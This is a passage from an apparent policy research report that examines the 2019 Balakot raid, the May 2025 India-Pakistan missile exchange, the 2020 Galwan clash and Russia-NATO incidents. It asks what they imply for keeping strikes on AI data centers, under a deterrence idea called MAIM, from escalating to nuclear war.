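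Harikumar explains that India used aircraft rather than surface-to-surface or cruise missiles because missiles are more dangerous, in part because they can carry different kinds of warhead and could provoke a disproportionate response. Delaney has a similar worry about Chinese missile strikes on American data centers. But according to Sood, India could reach Balakot by flying for four minutes in Pakistani airspace, and China has no comparably short route to a data center in Virginia or Texas.

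### What the bombs hit

Commercial satellite images show no sign of the destruction that India described. European Space Imaging's *Satellite Imagery confirms India missed target in Pakistan airstrike* (2019) found no damaged buildings in a picture taken the day after the raid. The National's *Satellite images show madrasa buildings still standing at scene of Indian bombing* (2019) reports that a sharp image from another company on 4 March showed at least six buildings standing and a scene virtually unchanged since April 2018. DFRLab's *Surgical Strike in Pakistan a Botched Operation?* found impacts only in the woods, about 100 meters from the nearest building.

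The Indian air force maintains that it hit the camp. Its internal review, as reported in NDTV's *Why Air Force Has Not Shown Video Proof Of Balakot Strike* (2019), concluded that the five bombs struck three of their four targets. This type of bomb goes through a roof and can kill people inside without bringing the building down, so satellite images might not show a hit. Officers showed a few journalists an image that they said proved a hit, but it could not be published. The craters among the trees are harder to explain if all five bombs hit buildings.

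Analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute at first thought India had probably missed on purpose at Balakot. According to Business Standard's *Some deterrence mathematics*, they reasoned that fewer than 0.2 percent of bombs of the type India used land more than ten meters off target, so India had probably hit what it aimed at and wanted only to show what it could do. The institute later suggested a programming error instead. Defence Journal's *Pulwama From Bluster to a Whimper* (2019), a Pakistani account, says the planners entered too low an elevation for the target, which made the bombs overshoot.

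An error is more likely than a deliberate miss. Harikumar says he timed the attack for an hour when the militants would be asleep, which would make little sense if he meant to miss. The air force also planned to fire six Crystal Maze missiles, which together with the bombs would have brought down a whole building. NDTV's sources say low cloud prevented this because a pilot has to steer the missile by sight in its last moments, while ThePrint blames the air force's firing procedures. Harikumar knew the weather would improve two days later, but politicians decided the exact date.

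India chose a limited target at Balakot, but it seems to have intended much more damage than it caused. Pakistan could say that the bombs had fallen on an empty hillside, and it had no dead there to avenge. If the raid had gone as planned, Pakistan's leaders might have faced a collapsed building with many dead inside. Anyone attacking data centers would face the same problem, because a strike that misses is easier for the victim to tolerate but leaves the computers running.

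### Pakistan's reply

Pakistan struck back the next morning. Harikumar counted eleven bombs at six places in Indian-held Kashmir, and none of the bombs caused damage. As with Balakot, it is hard to tell whether the attack was restrained or failed. Pakistan said it had meant the bombs to be harmless. In a statement published by ThePrint, its foreign office described the raid as a strike on a "non military target" from within Pakistani airspace, intended only to show Pakistan's will and ability to defend itself. Harikumar believed Indian fighters had disrupted the attack, and one of the places he lists was an ammunition depot. Sood writes that Pakistani aircraft crossed the Line of Control, while Harikumar says they took care not to.

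In the air battle that followed, an Indian controller ordered two MiG-21 pilots to turn back. One did, but the other, Abhinandan Varthaman, did not hear the call because Pakistan was jamming his radio. Pakistan shot him down and captured him. India says he first destroyed an F-16, but The Strategist's *Delivering the message* found no independent confirmation of this, or of Pakistan's claim to have shot down a second Indian jet. Indian air defenders also shot down one of their own helicopters. Harikumar calls this unpardonable and attributes it partly to men who were trigger-happy in their first combat.

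The reports of missile threats come from Dawn's *How Pakistan, India pulled back from brink of war* (2019), a reconstruction by Reuters. That evening India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, reportedly told the head of Pakistan's main intelligence service that India was prepared to escalate. A Pakistani minister and a Western diplomat separately said India had threatened to fire six missiles at targets in Pakistan. The minister said Pakistan had promised to fire three missiles for every Indian one. An Indian official denied knowing of any such threat, but Prime Minister Imran Khan told parliament the next day that there had been a threat of a missile attack overnight and that his army had been ready to retaliate. Reuters found no suggestion that the missiles would have carried nuclear warheads.

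Even so, each government told American officials that the other was readying nuclear weapons. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, later wrote that his staff took a few hours to convince each that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects some exaggeration and notes that talk of nuclear danger was a good way to get Washington involved. The threats subsided after American officials intervened and Pakistan promised to send the pilot home.

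Luck both eased and worsened the crisis that week. The bombs that missed probably made Pakistan's reply milder, but a jammed radio led to the capture of an Indian pilot, which brought on the worst night of the crisis. India had rejected missiles for its raid as too dangerous, yet within about 42 hours of the raid both countries were reportedly threatening to use them.

### Skillful management or growing force

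Sood argues that Indian and Pakistani leaders have "rather adeptly managed and contained escalation" after the initial violence in each crisis. India announced its 2016 and 2019 raids as completed operations against militants. Pakistan denied that the first had happened and answered the second with a raid that it also called limited. Sood thinks both countries' nuclear rhetoric has been milder than outsiders suppose, and that much of it was meant for voters at home or officials in Washington.

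Other writers see each crisis as permission to use more force in the next. Joshi (2024), in *Five Years of Balakot*, argues that the strike ended India's habit of deterring itself and cast doubt on Pakistan's nuclear red lines. Harikumar concluded that air power need not escalate a conflict and warned that India would "hit harder" next time. Sood concedes much of this, writing that India has increased the intensity and scope of its responses since 2016 and that Pakistan responded with increasing intensity in 2019 and 2025.

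Between 1999 and 2019, India became willing to strike farther across the Line of Control. In 1999 it would not let a pilot cross the line even to line up an attack. In 2016 its soldiers walked across, and in 2019 its aircraft bombed a target beyond Kashmir. The clashes did not become deadlier, as far more soldiers died at Kargil than in 2016 and 2019 combined. The change was also not steady, since India did not strike in 2001 or 2008, though restraint may not have been the only reason. Some of the people Sood spoke to believed that in 2008 India could not hit the militants' leaders without killing bystanders. If so, better weapons explain part of the change.

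The evidence that leaders managed the crisis skillfully is strongest for Kargil. India kept its aircraft from crossing the Line of Control through seven weeks of air attacks, despite the military disadvantage, even after Pakistani soldiers had, by Lambeth's account, captured and executed one of its pilots. The evidence is weaker for 2019. Leaders on both sides picked modest targets, but the raids did less harm than at least India intended, and the two governments apparently misread each other badly on the night of the missile threats. Joshua White, a former White House official quoted by Reuters, thought the confusion showed that neither country could easily control a crisis once it had begun.

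Joshi's claim about red lines also goes further than the evidence. In 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, said that Pakistan would use them only if its existence were at stake. Pakistan has since adopted a vaguer doctrine that covers smaller threats, but losing a hilltop camp that it denied having would not have come close to threatening its survival. Balakot shows that a nuclear-armed state can tolerate a raid on something it can do without. MAIM assumes that states will come to see AI compute as essential to their survival, and Balakot is little evidence of how they would respond to a raid on that.

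Both governments thought after 2019 that force had worked. The Stimson Center's *Three Years After Balakot* observes that each claimed victory and seems to have learned a different lesson. Indians concluded that they had room to strike Pakistan below the nuclear threshold, while Kidwai maintained that Pakistan's reply had restored stability and prevented any "new normal". If India believed it could safely strike again, and Pakistan believed it had to answer every strike, a larger exchange was likely after the next major terrorist attack.

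## The India–Pakistan strikes of May 2025

In the next major terrorist attack, on 22 April 2025, five gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in a meadow near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Survivors said the gunmen had singled out Hindu men. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles into Pakistan, and by 10 May the two countries were attacking each other's air bases. No two nuclear-armed states had ever fired missiles deep into each other's territory before.

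Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call the clash the worst direct violence between the two countries since Kargil. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, from the British research organization BASIC, uses 1971 as its comparison. The clash was severe because of the reach of the strikes rather than the death toll. The political scientist Christopher Clary, in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), puts the dead at fewer than 200, and Kargil probably killed several times as many.

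Clary wrote within three weeks of the ceasefire. Ladwig could also use later satellite imagery and two detailed military histories in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (2026). Operation Sindoor was India's name for its campaign. Clary and Ladwig both rely on public evidence, and the Indian and Pakistani governments each made claims they could not support.

### The first targets

Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups. Five were in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in Punjab, the heartland of Pakistan's army and economy. Seven of the nine were near Indian-administered Kashmir, and the Indian army apparently hit them with artillery and drones. The air force used cruise missiles and glide bombs against the other two, in the cities of Muridke and Bahawalpur. In 2019 India had sent aircraft toward Bahawalpur only as a decoy and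 had ruled out cruise missiles.

India again tried to make its attack look limited. Its spokesman called the strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory in nature" and stressed that they had hit no Pakistani military target. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India's director general of military operations, said that he tried to explain this to his Pakistani counterpart the same day, but that Pakistan turned down his request for a call.

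Pakistan said the strikes killed 40 civilians, including 15 children, while India said they killed more than 100 terrorists. Clary doubts that many militants were at the sites, because Pakistan had expected an attack for two weeks and had reportedly been clearing people out of likely targets. He sees the strikes mainly as a signal that no part of Pakistan was off limits.

### The air battle

Within hours Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft, though it claimed six. Indian officials would neither confirm nor deny losses, but said all their pilots were safe. Clary found evidence for up to four losses, while Ladwig is confident of only two. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* lists four by type: a Rafale, a Mirage, a MiG-29 and a Sukhoi-30. Many analysts attribute the losses to Chinese-made air-to-air missiles, but a retired Indian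 general thinks missiles fired from the ground are more likely, and Clary does not rule out friendly fire. There is no evidence that pilots from either side entered the other's airspace.

India may have lost some of these aircraft because of its restraint. An air force would normally start by attacking the radars and missile batteries that threaten its planes. India did not attack them on the first night, probably because they were military targets. An Indian defense attaché later blamed the losses on political restrictions of this kind, though senior commanders denied any political interference. Ladwig has no direct evidence of such an order, but he thinks India's choice of targets is consistent with one.

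India dropped its rule against striking military targets after about a day in 2025, whereas at Kargil it had kept to a limit that put its forces at a similar disadvantage throughout the war.

Clary thinks the fighting could have ended on 7 May. India had hit its targets, and Pakistan had shown that it could inflict losses on India in response. Pakistani leaders apparently decided that those losses were not enough to deter the next attack.

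### Drones and radars

That night, according to India, Pakistan sent drones and missiles against fifteen places in northern and western India. A history that Ladwig cites estimates that Pakistan launched over 300 drones that night and about 600 the next. Many were cheap decoys, perhaps meant to make Indian radars switch on and reveal their positions. They did little damage.

On the morning of 8 May, India attacked Pakistani air defenses with loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. India used the Israeli-designed Harpy and Harop, which can home in on a radar's signal. It described the attack as a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity as Pakistan" and said it had knocked out a radar at Lahore. Pakistan acknowledged four wounded soldiers and some damaged equipment. India struck four more air-defense sites that night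 or the next morning.

The two countries did not agree on who was retaliating. Pakistan denied its drone attacks until the last night of the conflict, so the Pakistani public saw India's reply as a fresh attack, and Pakistan's chief military spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Even Pakistanis who believed India's account may have thought that a strike on Lahore, their second-largest city, was out of proportion to raids on much smaller Indian cities. Each radar India destroyed also left Pakistan more exposed to a larger air attack, so a Pakistani general could reasonably fear that strikes India could call proportionate were the start of an air campaign.

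Meanwhile, fire from artillery, mortars and occasionally tanks killed more than 50 people along the Line of Control, perhaps most of the deaths in the conflict. But neither army tried to seize territory, and ground troops did not exchange fire along the border south of Kashmir. The two navies maneuvered but did not fight.

### The air bases

India and Pakistan each say that the other escalated first on the night of 9–10 May. BusinessWorld's *How India and Pakistan pulled back from the brink*, a Reuters reconstruction, reports India's claim that Pakistan attacked at least 26 places in the early hours, and Pakistan's claim that it struck only after India had hit its air bases. Soon after midnight, Indian air defenses apparently intercepted an object near Sirsa, 130 kilometers inside India. Indian journalists identified it as a Pakistani ballistic missile. At about 1:45 a.m. Pakistani time,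 Pakistan's military spokesman said that India had fired six missiles that landed in India's own state of Punjab. Clary found no evidence of this. He suggests that Pakistan either wanted a pretext for using missiles itself or had misread signs of the imminent Indian attack.

India struck at least eleven sites that night and morning. The first wave hit Nur Khan air base, a 20-minute drive from Pakistan's capital, along with other air bases and a drone base at Murid. A resident near Nur Khan heard the first explosion at 2:09 a.m. The second wave, at around ten in the morning by Ladwig's account, hit the runways at Sargodha, an F-16 maintenance hangar at Jacobabad and a hangar for radar aircraft at Bholari. The Deccan Chronicle's *Op Sindoor Drone Hit Pak's Kirana Hills by Accident* reports that General Anil Chauhan, then the head of India's armed forces, later said India had chosen Bholari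 because of bad weather at the primary target, Skardu, a base it had left alone throughout the Kargil war.

The second wave seems to have come after Pakistan began looking for a way to stop the fighting. Indian officials reportedly told parliament that Ghai's Pakistani counterpart first tried to telephone him at 9:15 a.m. Indian time. According to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor* (2026), Chauhan has confirmed that India kept Sargodha on its list of approved targets even after Pakistan sought talks, partly because India wanted to strike last.

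Pakistan counterattacked with its heaviest strikes of the conflict, using larger attack drones than before and, for the first time against India, conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles. Pakistan claimed major damage at 15 air bases. India admitted limited damage at four places, and Clary found no clear visual evidence of more. Missiles of that size usually leave marks visible in satellite images, so he thinks most or all of them missed or were intercepted.

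Satellite images confirm damage at most of the air bases India said it had hit. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control specialist, judged that the damage was "not of the sort that would disable them". Repairs to the runway at Sargodha were visible by 11 May.

On the morning of 10 May, Pakistani officials announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. About three hours later, the defense minister said that no meeting had been scheduled. The two military operations chiefs agreed on a ceasefire that afternoon, after American diplomats passed messages between the governments.

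In three days India had gone from attacking militant buildings to attacking radars and then air bases. One of those bases, Nur Khan, is just over a mile from the headquarters of the organization that plans Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons. India knew how sensitive the location was, and the air marshal who briefed reporters paused to remind them that "Chaklala is Islamabad", referring to the military district around the base. India also fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which Pakistan believes can carry nuclear warheads, though India says they carry only conventional ones. Clary judges that India may have been knocking on doors but "remained several doors away from the nuclear one". He also told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen more danger in the attack than India intended.

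### Kirana Hills

Soon after the ceasefire, rumors spread that India had struck Kirana Hills, a site about ten kilometers north of Sargodha where Pakistan is believed to store nuclear weapons. The Indian air force denied it. Clary, writing that month, found little evidence of a strike, and most of it consisted of false reports of radiation leaks and video of uncertain origin.

On 25 August 2026 Chauhan, who had retired in May, gave a different account at a talk in New Delhi. According to The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak’s Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026), he said India had sent many loitering munitions toward Sargodha to find radars before it bombed the air base. He said one of them, a Harop, found no radar, kept searching until it ran low on fuel, and came down on the hills. Telangana Today's *Loitering munition may have hit Pakistan’s Kirana Hills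 during Op Sindoor* (2026) reports that he said only that this may have happened. Chauhan insisted that India had not targeted the site.

Pakistan rejected his account. A foreign ministry spokesman said that "no strategic asset or sensitive infrastructure was compromised" (The Week, *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills*, 2026). The statement does not quite rule out that a drone hit an empty hillside.

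There is also some reason to doubt that the hit on Kirana Hills was an accident. Ladwig writes that satellite imagery confirmed strikes on the entrances to underground complexes near Murid and Sargodha, and that the Sargodha complex is reputed to hold nuclear warheads. He does not name Kirana Hills but seems to mean the same place, and a drone that had run out of fuel would be unlikely to hit a tunnel entrance by chance. A July 2025 Times of India headline attributed a hit on Kirana Hills to a missile; it appears in a collection of press clippings by DRDO, India's defense research agency. Dhruv Katoch, a retired Indian general quoted in Prokerala's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026), accepts that India did not mean to hit the hills but says the hit was very accurate.

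Public evidence does not settle whether the strike was deliberate. Chauhan would have an obvious motive to call a deliberate strike an accident, but a deliberate attack on a nuclear store would not have fit the rest of India's targeting, and Ladwig finds no evidence that India was aiming at nuclear weapons.

If Chauhan is right, even careful planning cannot give political leaders full control over a strike. Leaders can approve a list of targets, but a loitering munition searches for its own, and nobody chose where this one fell. Pakistan may have contributed by accident, as Clary suggests that its crews may have been using their radars less to protect them from attack, which would have left a radar-hunting drone without a target.

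Pakistan also had no way to know whether such a hit was deliberate. India took fifteen months to offer this explanation, and during the fighting its commanders may not have known where every drone had landed, in which case they could not have reassured Pakistan. K. P. Fabian, a former Indian diplomat also quoted by Prokerala, thinks Pakistan may have seen the drone as part of a plan to attack its nuclear weapons. He thinks Indian officers are hinting that this fear made Pakistan ask for a ceasefire. Katoch thinks the incident drew in the United States. Neither offers evidence, and it is unclear when the drone hit. American officials had already received alarming intelligence by 9 May, before the strikes on the air bases, but the press did not report what it was.

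An attack on a data center would probably use missiles aimed at fixed coordinates, which are less likely to stray. But the attacker might first have to suppress air defenses with weapons like the Harop, and some of those defenses could be near nuclear forces.

### Can deep strikes be contained?

Ladwig concludes, with reservations, that they can. He calls India's approach "bounded punishment", a short series of precise strikes that inflict real military damage but are limited in targets, scope and duration. He thinks it is most feasible when both sides have reasons to stop and the targets are militarily important but their loss is politically tolerable. The May 2025 strikes met those conditions well enough for India to hit air bases across a nuclear-armed country without causing a full-scale war. This is much stronger evidence than Balakot, where the bombs probably missed.

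But it was the 7 May attack that India presented as limited and complete, and that attack did not end the fighting. India said afterwards that it would strike again only in response to Pakistani attacks. Attacks continued for three more nights, and each time a side attacked, it did so on a larger scale than before or aimed at more sensitive targets. By the definitions used here, the May 2025 fighting was a limited clash that began with a failed bounded strike.

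The strikes also had a different purpose from an attack on AI compute. Ladwig distinguishes bounded punishment from denial, which means destroying an enemy's ability to do something. India could make its point with a crater that Pakistan would soon fill in. A state trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence would need to destroy something the rival could not quickly replace.

India's air defenses probably also helped to contain the fighting. Prime Minister Modi had told the American vice president, JD Vance, that India would answer any Pakistani escalation with greater force. Both countries hit the other's bases, but India did much more harm. Because Pakistan's missiles did so little damage, Modi never had to decide how to respond to a wrecked air base and dozens of dead crew.

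BASIC attributes the end of the fighting to "mutual confidence", each side's belief that the other will not force it into a humiliating defeat or escalate to nuclear use. India and Pakistan have had decades of crises to develop this confidence. MAIM assumes that governments will think they are about to lose their place in the world permanently, and a government that thought so would have little reason for such confidence.

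### Were four days too short to tell?

In Schram's model, the danger of nuclear war grows with the time spent fighting. If the chance of nuclear use was 1% a day, the two countries had a 96% chance of getting through four days without it. If it was 10% a day, they still had a 66% chance. The outcome is therefore good evidence against a very high daily risk, but weak evidence about whether the risk was small or serious. Over four weeks, the chance of avoiding nuclear use would fall to 75% at the lower rate and about 5% at the higher one.

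The daily risk was probably also rising. India added a more sensitive kind of target every day or two, and it is unclear what it would have hit after the air bases. Ladwig warns that in a longer war, conventional strikes could damage equipment connected to nuclear forces, or look like preparation for disarming the other side. A long war would also use up the precision missiles that India's careful targeting depended on. *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) predicts that the next war will escalate further.

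However, the conflict was short partly because both governments chose to stop. Clary points out that by the morning of 10 May the sequence of attacks was so confused that either government could have claimed it was its turn to strike. He also thinks that both had calibrated their attacks throughout, even though each was sometimes surprised by what the other did. A study of how states limit wars should count the ability to end one after four days as a form of control.

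The Kargil war lasted far longer, but no two nuclear-armed states have yet attacked each other's heartlands for weeks, so nobody knows whether India and Pakistan could have kept such a war limited. That uncertainty would matter even to an attacker who planned only one night of strikes on data centers if the victim decided to fight on, as Pakistan did on 7 May.

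## Galwan in 2020 and the ban on firearms at the China–India border

In 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought for hours in the Galwan Valley in the Himalayas, killing at least 24 men without firing a shot. Their governments had agreed in 1996 not to open fire near the border. Galwan is the best evidence from any clash between nuclear-armed states that an agreed limit on weapons can hold during a deadly fight.

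### The border agreements

China and India fought a war over their border in 1962 and still disagree about where it runs. They have also never agreed on the exact course of the Line of Actual Control, which separates their troops. In an interview with Rana (2026), *‘Face-offs with pla not new, but we must be alert’*, the retired Indian general Sanjay Kulkarni says the frontier is 3,488 kilometers long by India's count and about 2,000 by China's. Both armies patrol some of the same ground, and their patrols sometimes meet.

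The Hindu traces the first border agreement, the *Agreement on the Maintenance of Peace and Tranquility* (1993), to a years-long stand-off that began in 1986 at Sumdorong Chu, in the east. In the agreement, the two governments promised to respect the line until they settled the border. *India-China Border Agreements* (Kumar, 2020) quotes its main terms, which bar either side from using or threatening force "by any means" and require soldiers who cross the line to pull back at once when the other side warns them.

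The ban on gunfire comes from a second agreement, signed in 1996. Under one article, neither army may open fire, set off explosions, or hunt with guns or explosives within two kilometers of the line. The article also bans hazardous chemicals, so it reads more like a safety regulation than a rule for battle. Other articles limit military exercises near the line to about 15,000 troops and require notice of any with more than about 5,000.

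The 2005 protocol *Modalities for the Implementation of Confidence Building Measures in the Military Field* added a procedure for patrols that come face to face. Both must stop and return to their bases at the same time. They then report to their headquarters, which can arrange talks. Throughout, they must treat each other with courtesy and leave no marks or signs on the spot.

These rules did not require soldiers to leave their guns behind. After Galwan, the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi asked why the government had sent soldiers to their deaths unarmed. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, replied that border troops, including those at Galwan, always carry arms but by long practice do not use them in face-offs (Rediff's *Border troops always carry arms, clarifies Jaishankar* (2020)). Sources quoted in ThePrint's *India changes rules of engagement at LAC after Galwan Valley clash*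 said that not everyone on patrol carried a loaded weapon, which may be consistent with Jaishankar's reply.

The agreements did not settle the territorial dispute, so patrols kept confronting each other, and both armies equipped themselves to fight without guns. After a brawl at Pangong Lake on 5 May 2020, India gave its soldiers there body armor, shields and batons. Kulkarni says the Chinese improvised sticks studded with thorns and clubs wrapped in barbed wire.

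### The night of 15 June

By most Indian accounts, the fight at Galwan began when an Indian party went to check that Chinese troops had removed a post, as commanders had agreed some days earlier. China's foreign minister said the Indians had deliberately provoked and started the violence. According to the defense publisher Janes, Chinese state television later released footage of a confrontation that lasted for hours, with some soldiers carrying sticks and iron rods. Liu writes in the South China Morning Post that others fought with rocks or their bare hands.

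India announced 20 deaths, including the battalion commander, Colonel Santosh Babu. Liu reports 76 injured. Chinese troops captured ten Indian soldiers and released them three days later after negotiations. China acknowledged four deaths, though not until February 2021. One died while crossing the river to help his comrades, according to Chinese state media quoted by Janes. Indian politicians and some foreign news reports have put China's losses at about 40 or more, but nobody has published evidence that would settle the number.

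### Why nobody fired

The soldiers at Galwan broke most of the rules their governments had agreed on, but they obeyed the ban on firing. They used force, and they did not stop and return to their bases. At least one side must have been on ground that the other considered its own.

That ban was the easiest rule to follow because it did not depend on an agreed map. Without one, two patrols can each sincerely believe that the other has crossed the line. The 1996 agreement recognized that some of its provisions would not fully work until the governments agreed on where the line ran. The Delhi Policy Group, an Indian think tank, notes that the agreement called for an exchange of maps for this purpose, yet in 2026 the two governments were still discussing how to improve their understanding of the line. The ban is also easier to monitor than limits on troop numbers, because people can notice a gunshot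 without special equipment but troop numbers are hard to check from the ground. *Cooperative Monitoring for Confidence Building*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, looked for monitoring techniques that could help with troop limits.

Thomas Schelling made a similar point about poison gas in the Second World War. Enemies can settle on "no gas" without discussing it, but "some gas" would require them to settle how much, and against whom. "No shooting" is equally simple, and it probably saved many lives at Galwan, since a man with a club can attack only someone within reach. Gunfire could have killed dozens of men in minutes and given commanders a reason to call in artillery.

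The fighting on the Ussuri in 1969 suggests what might have happened at Galwan without the ban on firearms. Border guards on the Ussuri were also used to brawling, but they had no agreement against shooting, and the gunfire at Zhenbao led to a much larger battle within two weeks. The comparison is far from exact, because China had planned the Zhenbao ambush, while nobody has shown that either government planned to kill at Galwan.

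It is hard to tell how much of the restraint came from the written rule. Kulkarni remembers face-offs in the 1980s, before any of the agreements, in which patrols camped opposite each other for a week or more until their rations ran out, and nobody fired. Janes calls Galwan the most serious confrontation on the border since 1975, so the border had been fairly quiet for two decades before the 1996 agreement. The negotiators were probably writing down an existing habit. Even so, both sides thought the text mattered. Jaishankar cited the agreements to explain why Indian soldiers did not shoot. In Global Times' *India Lifting Arms Rules at Border Endangers Its Own Security* (2020), Lin Minwang, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, credited them with keeping firearms out of the clash.

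Lin, speaking to a Chinese state newspaper a week after the clash, also complained that the agreements had encouraged Indian troops to provoke Chinese ones. Kulkarni blames China for much the same behavior, saying that it uses constant pressure to win without fighting. But both complaints share the plausible idea that soldiers may be readier to start a brawl if they trust that nobody will shoot. This resembles the stability–instability paradox on a small scale. The brawl at Galwan, fought by hundreds of men with iron rods, still killed 24 of them.

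### New orders and the first shots

Within days of the clash, India let local commanders choose their own tactics. Two officers quoted in The Business Standard's *‘No restrictions on using firearms’* said this included using guns in "extraordinary situations". India told China about the change through military and diplomatic channels, which was safer than letting Chinese patrols discover it for themselves. But the rule became less clear, because each commander had to judge which situations were extraordinary. Lin warned that Chinese troops would not hesitate to respond if Indian troops opened fire.

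On 7 September 2020 soldiers fired near Mukhpari, a peak south of Pangong Lake. These were the first shots that either government had acknowledged on the border in 45 years. Each accused the other of firing into the air, so outsiders could tell that someone had broken the rule but not who. India's new orders may have contributed, but Indian troops had also occupied heights in the area a week earlier, and if India's account is right, Chinese soldiers fired the shots.

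The shots hit nobody and did not lead to a firefight. When soldiers brawled again in December 2022, at Yangtse in the eastern state of Arunachal Pradesh, they fought without guns. The habit of not using firearms survived the change in India's orders, though in a weaker form.

### The long stand-off

The ban on gunfire did little to resolve the wider confrontation. In September 2020, India's defense minister told parliament that China's conduct was "in complete violation of all mutually agreed norms" and that it had massed troops and weapons along the line and behind it, The Wire reported. According to Janes, each side mobilized about 50,000 troops after the clash.

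The armies separated one place at a time. They began to pull back from Pangong Lake in February 2021, as India's defense minister announced in *Raksha Mantri Shri Rajnath Singh’s statement in Rajya Sabha* (2021), and had pulled back from two more areas by September 2022. In October 2024 the governments agreed on patrolling arrangements for the remaining areas. According to Bhat (2026), in *Sino-Indian transactions of territory and trade*, Indian soldiers could again reach four patrol points at Depsang that Chinese troops had blocked, and China later cut its troops in eastern Ladakh to about half their peak number. India's defense ministry also reported a significant reduction in 2025 but said that India's own deployment remained "robust" (Pasricha, 2026, *India says China has scaled back troop numbers along their border*).

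In August 2026 China and India agreed to add two military hotlines and two places for senior commanders to meet (Xinhua's *China-India boundary meeting reaches 8-point consensus* (2026)). But their patrols were already confronting each other again that summer in Arunachal Pradesh. The head of India's border police said in October that some of the face-offs were continuing. Unnamed officials then said he had not meant any particular incident (IANS's *'No specific incident'* (2026)). India's foreign ministry would not give details but blamed such disturbances on Chinese troops who depart from "established patrolling patterns" (Jacob's *India says Chinese deviation from established patrolling patterns disturbs LAC situation* (2026)).

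Generals held talks from September into November. *India-China Military Talks Focus On Arunachal Tensions* (Bhattacharjya, 2026) quotes a source as saying that "de-escalation was visible" on the ground. News reports of these face-offs mention no gunfire.

### The absence of nuclear threats

Neither government brought up its nuclear weapons over Galwan. Sood finds nuclear rhetoric "noticeably absent" on both sides since 2020 and offers two possible reasons. One is that both countries have promised never to use nuclear weapons first, which makes threats over a border fight less believable. The other is that China, which measures itself against the United States, may think that threatening a weaker rival would lower its own standing. He finds it hard to say which reason matters more because the two governments do not discuss nuclear matters with each other.

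Sood also argues that China, as the stronger power, has little reason to make nuclear threats over remote mountains that matter less to it than Taiwan. India has tried to block Chinese advances with more troops rather than threats. Sood thinks neither country endangers the other's existence as long as the conflict stays in eastern Ladakh. But he warns that China could behave differently if it came to see the United States as a threat to its survival.

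These explanations make Galwan less useful as a guide to higher-stakes conflicts. The ban on firearms held in a fight over frontier land that neither country needed for its survival. A government would be much more tempted to break a similar rule if it expected to lose everything by keeping it.

### Could a similar rule protect AI compute?

The United States and China appear to have no agreement that specifically forbids attacks on data centers. The UN Charter places a general ban on the use of force between states, much as the 1993 agreement did between China and India. The laws of war protect civilian buildings, but a data center that serves an army may be a lawful target. UN members have also endorsed a voluntary norm against damaging one another's critical infrastructure through cyber operations, which are among the hardest attacks to trace.

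A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan comes closer to a model for protecting data centers. Each country promises not to attack the other's nuclear installations, and every January they exchange lists of the sites the agreement covers. A similar list of data centers would leave less room to argue about which buildings are off limits. It would also give an attacker a list of targets, though the largest data centers are hard to hide anyway.

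Galwan suggests that such a rule should ban a type of weapon rather than a type of harm. If two governments promised never to interfere with each other's AI projects, they would struggle to detect violations, because either a hacker or an ordinary bug could make a training run fail. A promise not to use missiles, bombs or other explosives against data centers would be easier to check, since satellites can photograph the damage and radar can often track a missile to its source. Hired saboteurs with explosives would still be hard to trace. Governments could also still launch cyberattacks, just as Chinese and Indian soldiers could still use clubs, and they might do so more freely if they trusted that nobody would respond with bombs.

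The first violation of a rule against attacking data centers would also do more damage than the first violation did in the Himalayas. The soldiers near Mukhpari broke the ban on firearms by firing into the air, so their commanders could step back without any deaths to avenge. The first missile to hit a data center would destroy some of what the rule was meant to protect. The rule also would not help a government keep a strike limited. At Galwan both sides kept to the ban on firearms, but a government that bombed a data center would break the rule with its first strike and could hardly count on the other side to respect any limit it proposed next.

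## Military incidents between Russia and NATO states since 2015

Russia and the NATO states have no agreement like the Himalayan ban on gunfire, and their forces have repeatedly fired on each other, collided or crossed each other's borders since 2015. Three NATO members, the United States, Britain and France, have nuclear weapons. The incidents are mostly milder than the Asian clashes, and none led to open fighting between Russian and NATO regular forces. But they are numerous and show in some detail how governments keep an incident from escalating.

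### Turkey and the Russian bomber

On 24 November 2015 a Turkish F-16 shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber at Turkey's border with Syria, where Russia had begun an air campaign two months earlier. Turkey said the bomber had ignored ten warnings and spent 17 seconds in Turkish airspace. Russia said the bomber had never left Syrian airspace. Rebels shot the pilot dead as he parachuted down, and a Russian marine died trying to rescue the navigator.

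The shootdown was deliberate. Turkey had treated military aircraft approaching from Syria as threats since 2012, when Syrian forces shot down a Turkish jet, and Prime Minister Ahmet Davutoğlu said at first that he had given the order. The story changed in 2016 as relations with Russia improved. Turkish police arrested the two pilots after the failed coup that July, and some Turkish politicians blamed them for the shootdown.

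President Vladimir Putin called the shootdown a "stab in the back", but he retaliated mainly against Turkey's economy. Russia banned package tours to Turkey and imports of many Turkish fruits and vegetables, and the number of Russian visitors fell by about three quarters in 2016. It also moved advanced air-defense missiles to Syria. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, sent a letter of regret in June 2016, after which Russia began to lift the penalties. Unlike a missile attack on an air base, a trade ban can be reversed in return for an apology.

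NATO held an emergency meeting at Turkey's request on the day of the shootdown. The allies supported Turkey's account of where the bomber had flown but called for calm.

### American troops and Russian mercenaries at Khasham

The deadliest incident took place in eastern Syria, where Russia and the United States supported different sides. In October 2015 the two countries had signed an air safety memorandum that set up a channel for preventing clashes, according to Sandboxx's *How US Special Forces took on Wagner Group mercenaries*. The Euphrates River roughly separated the ground forces that each country supported.

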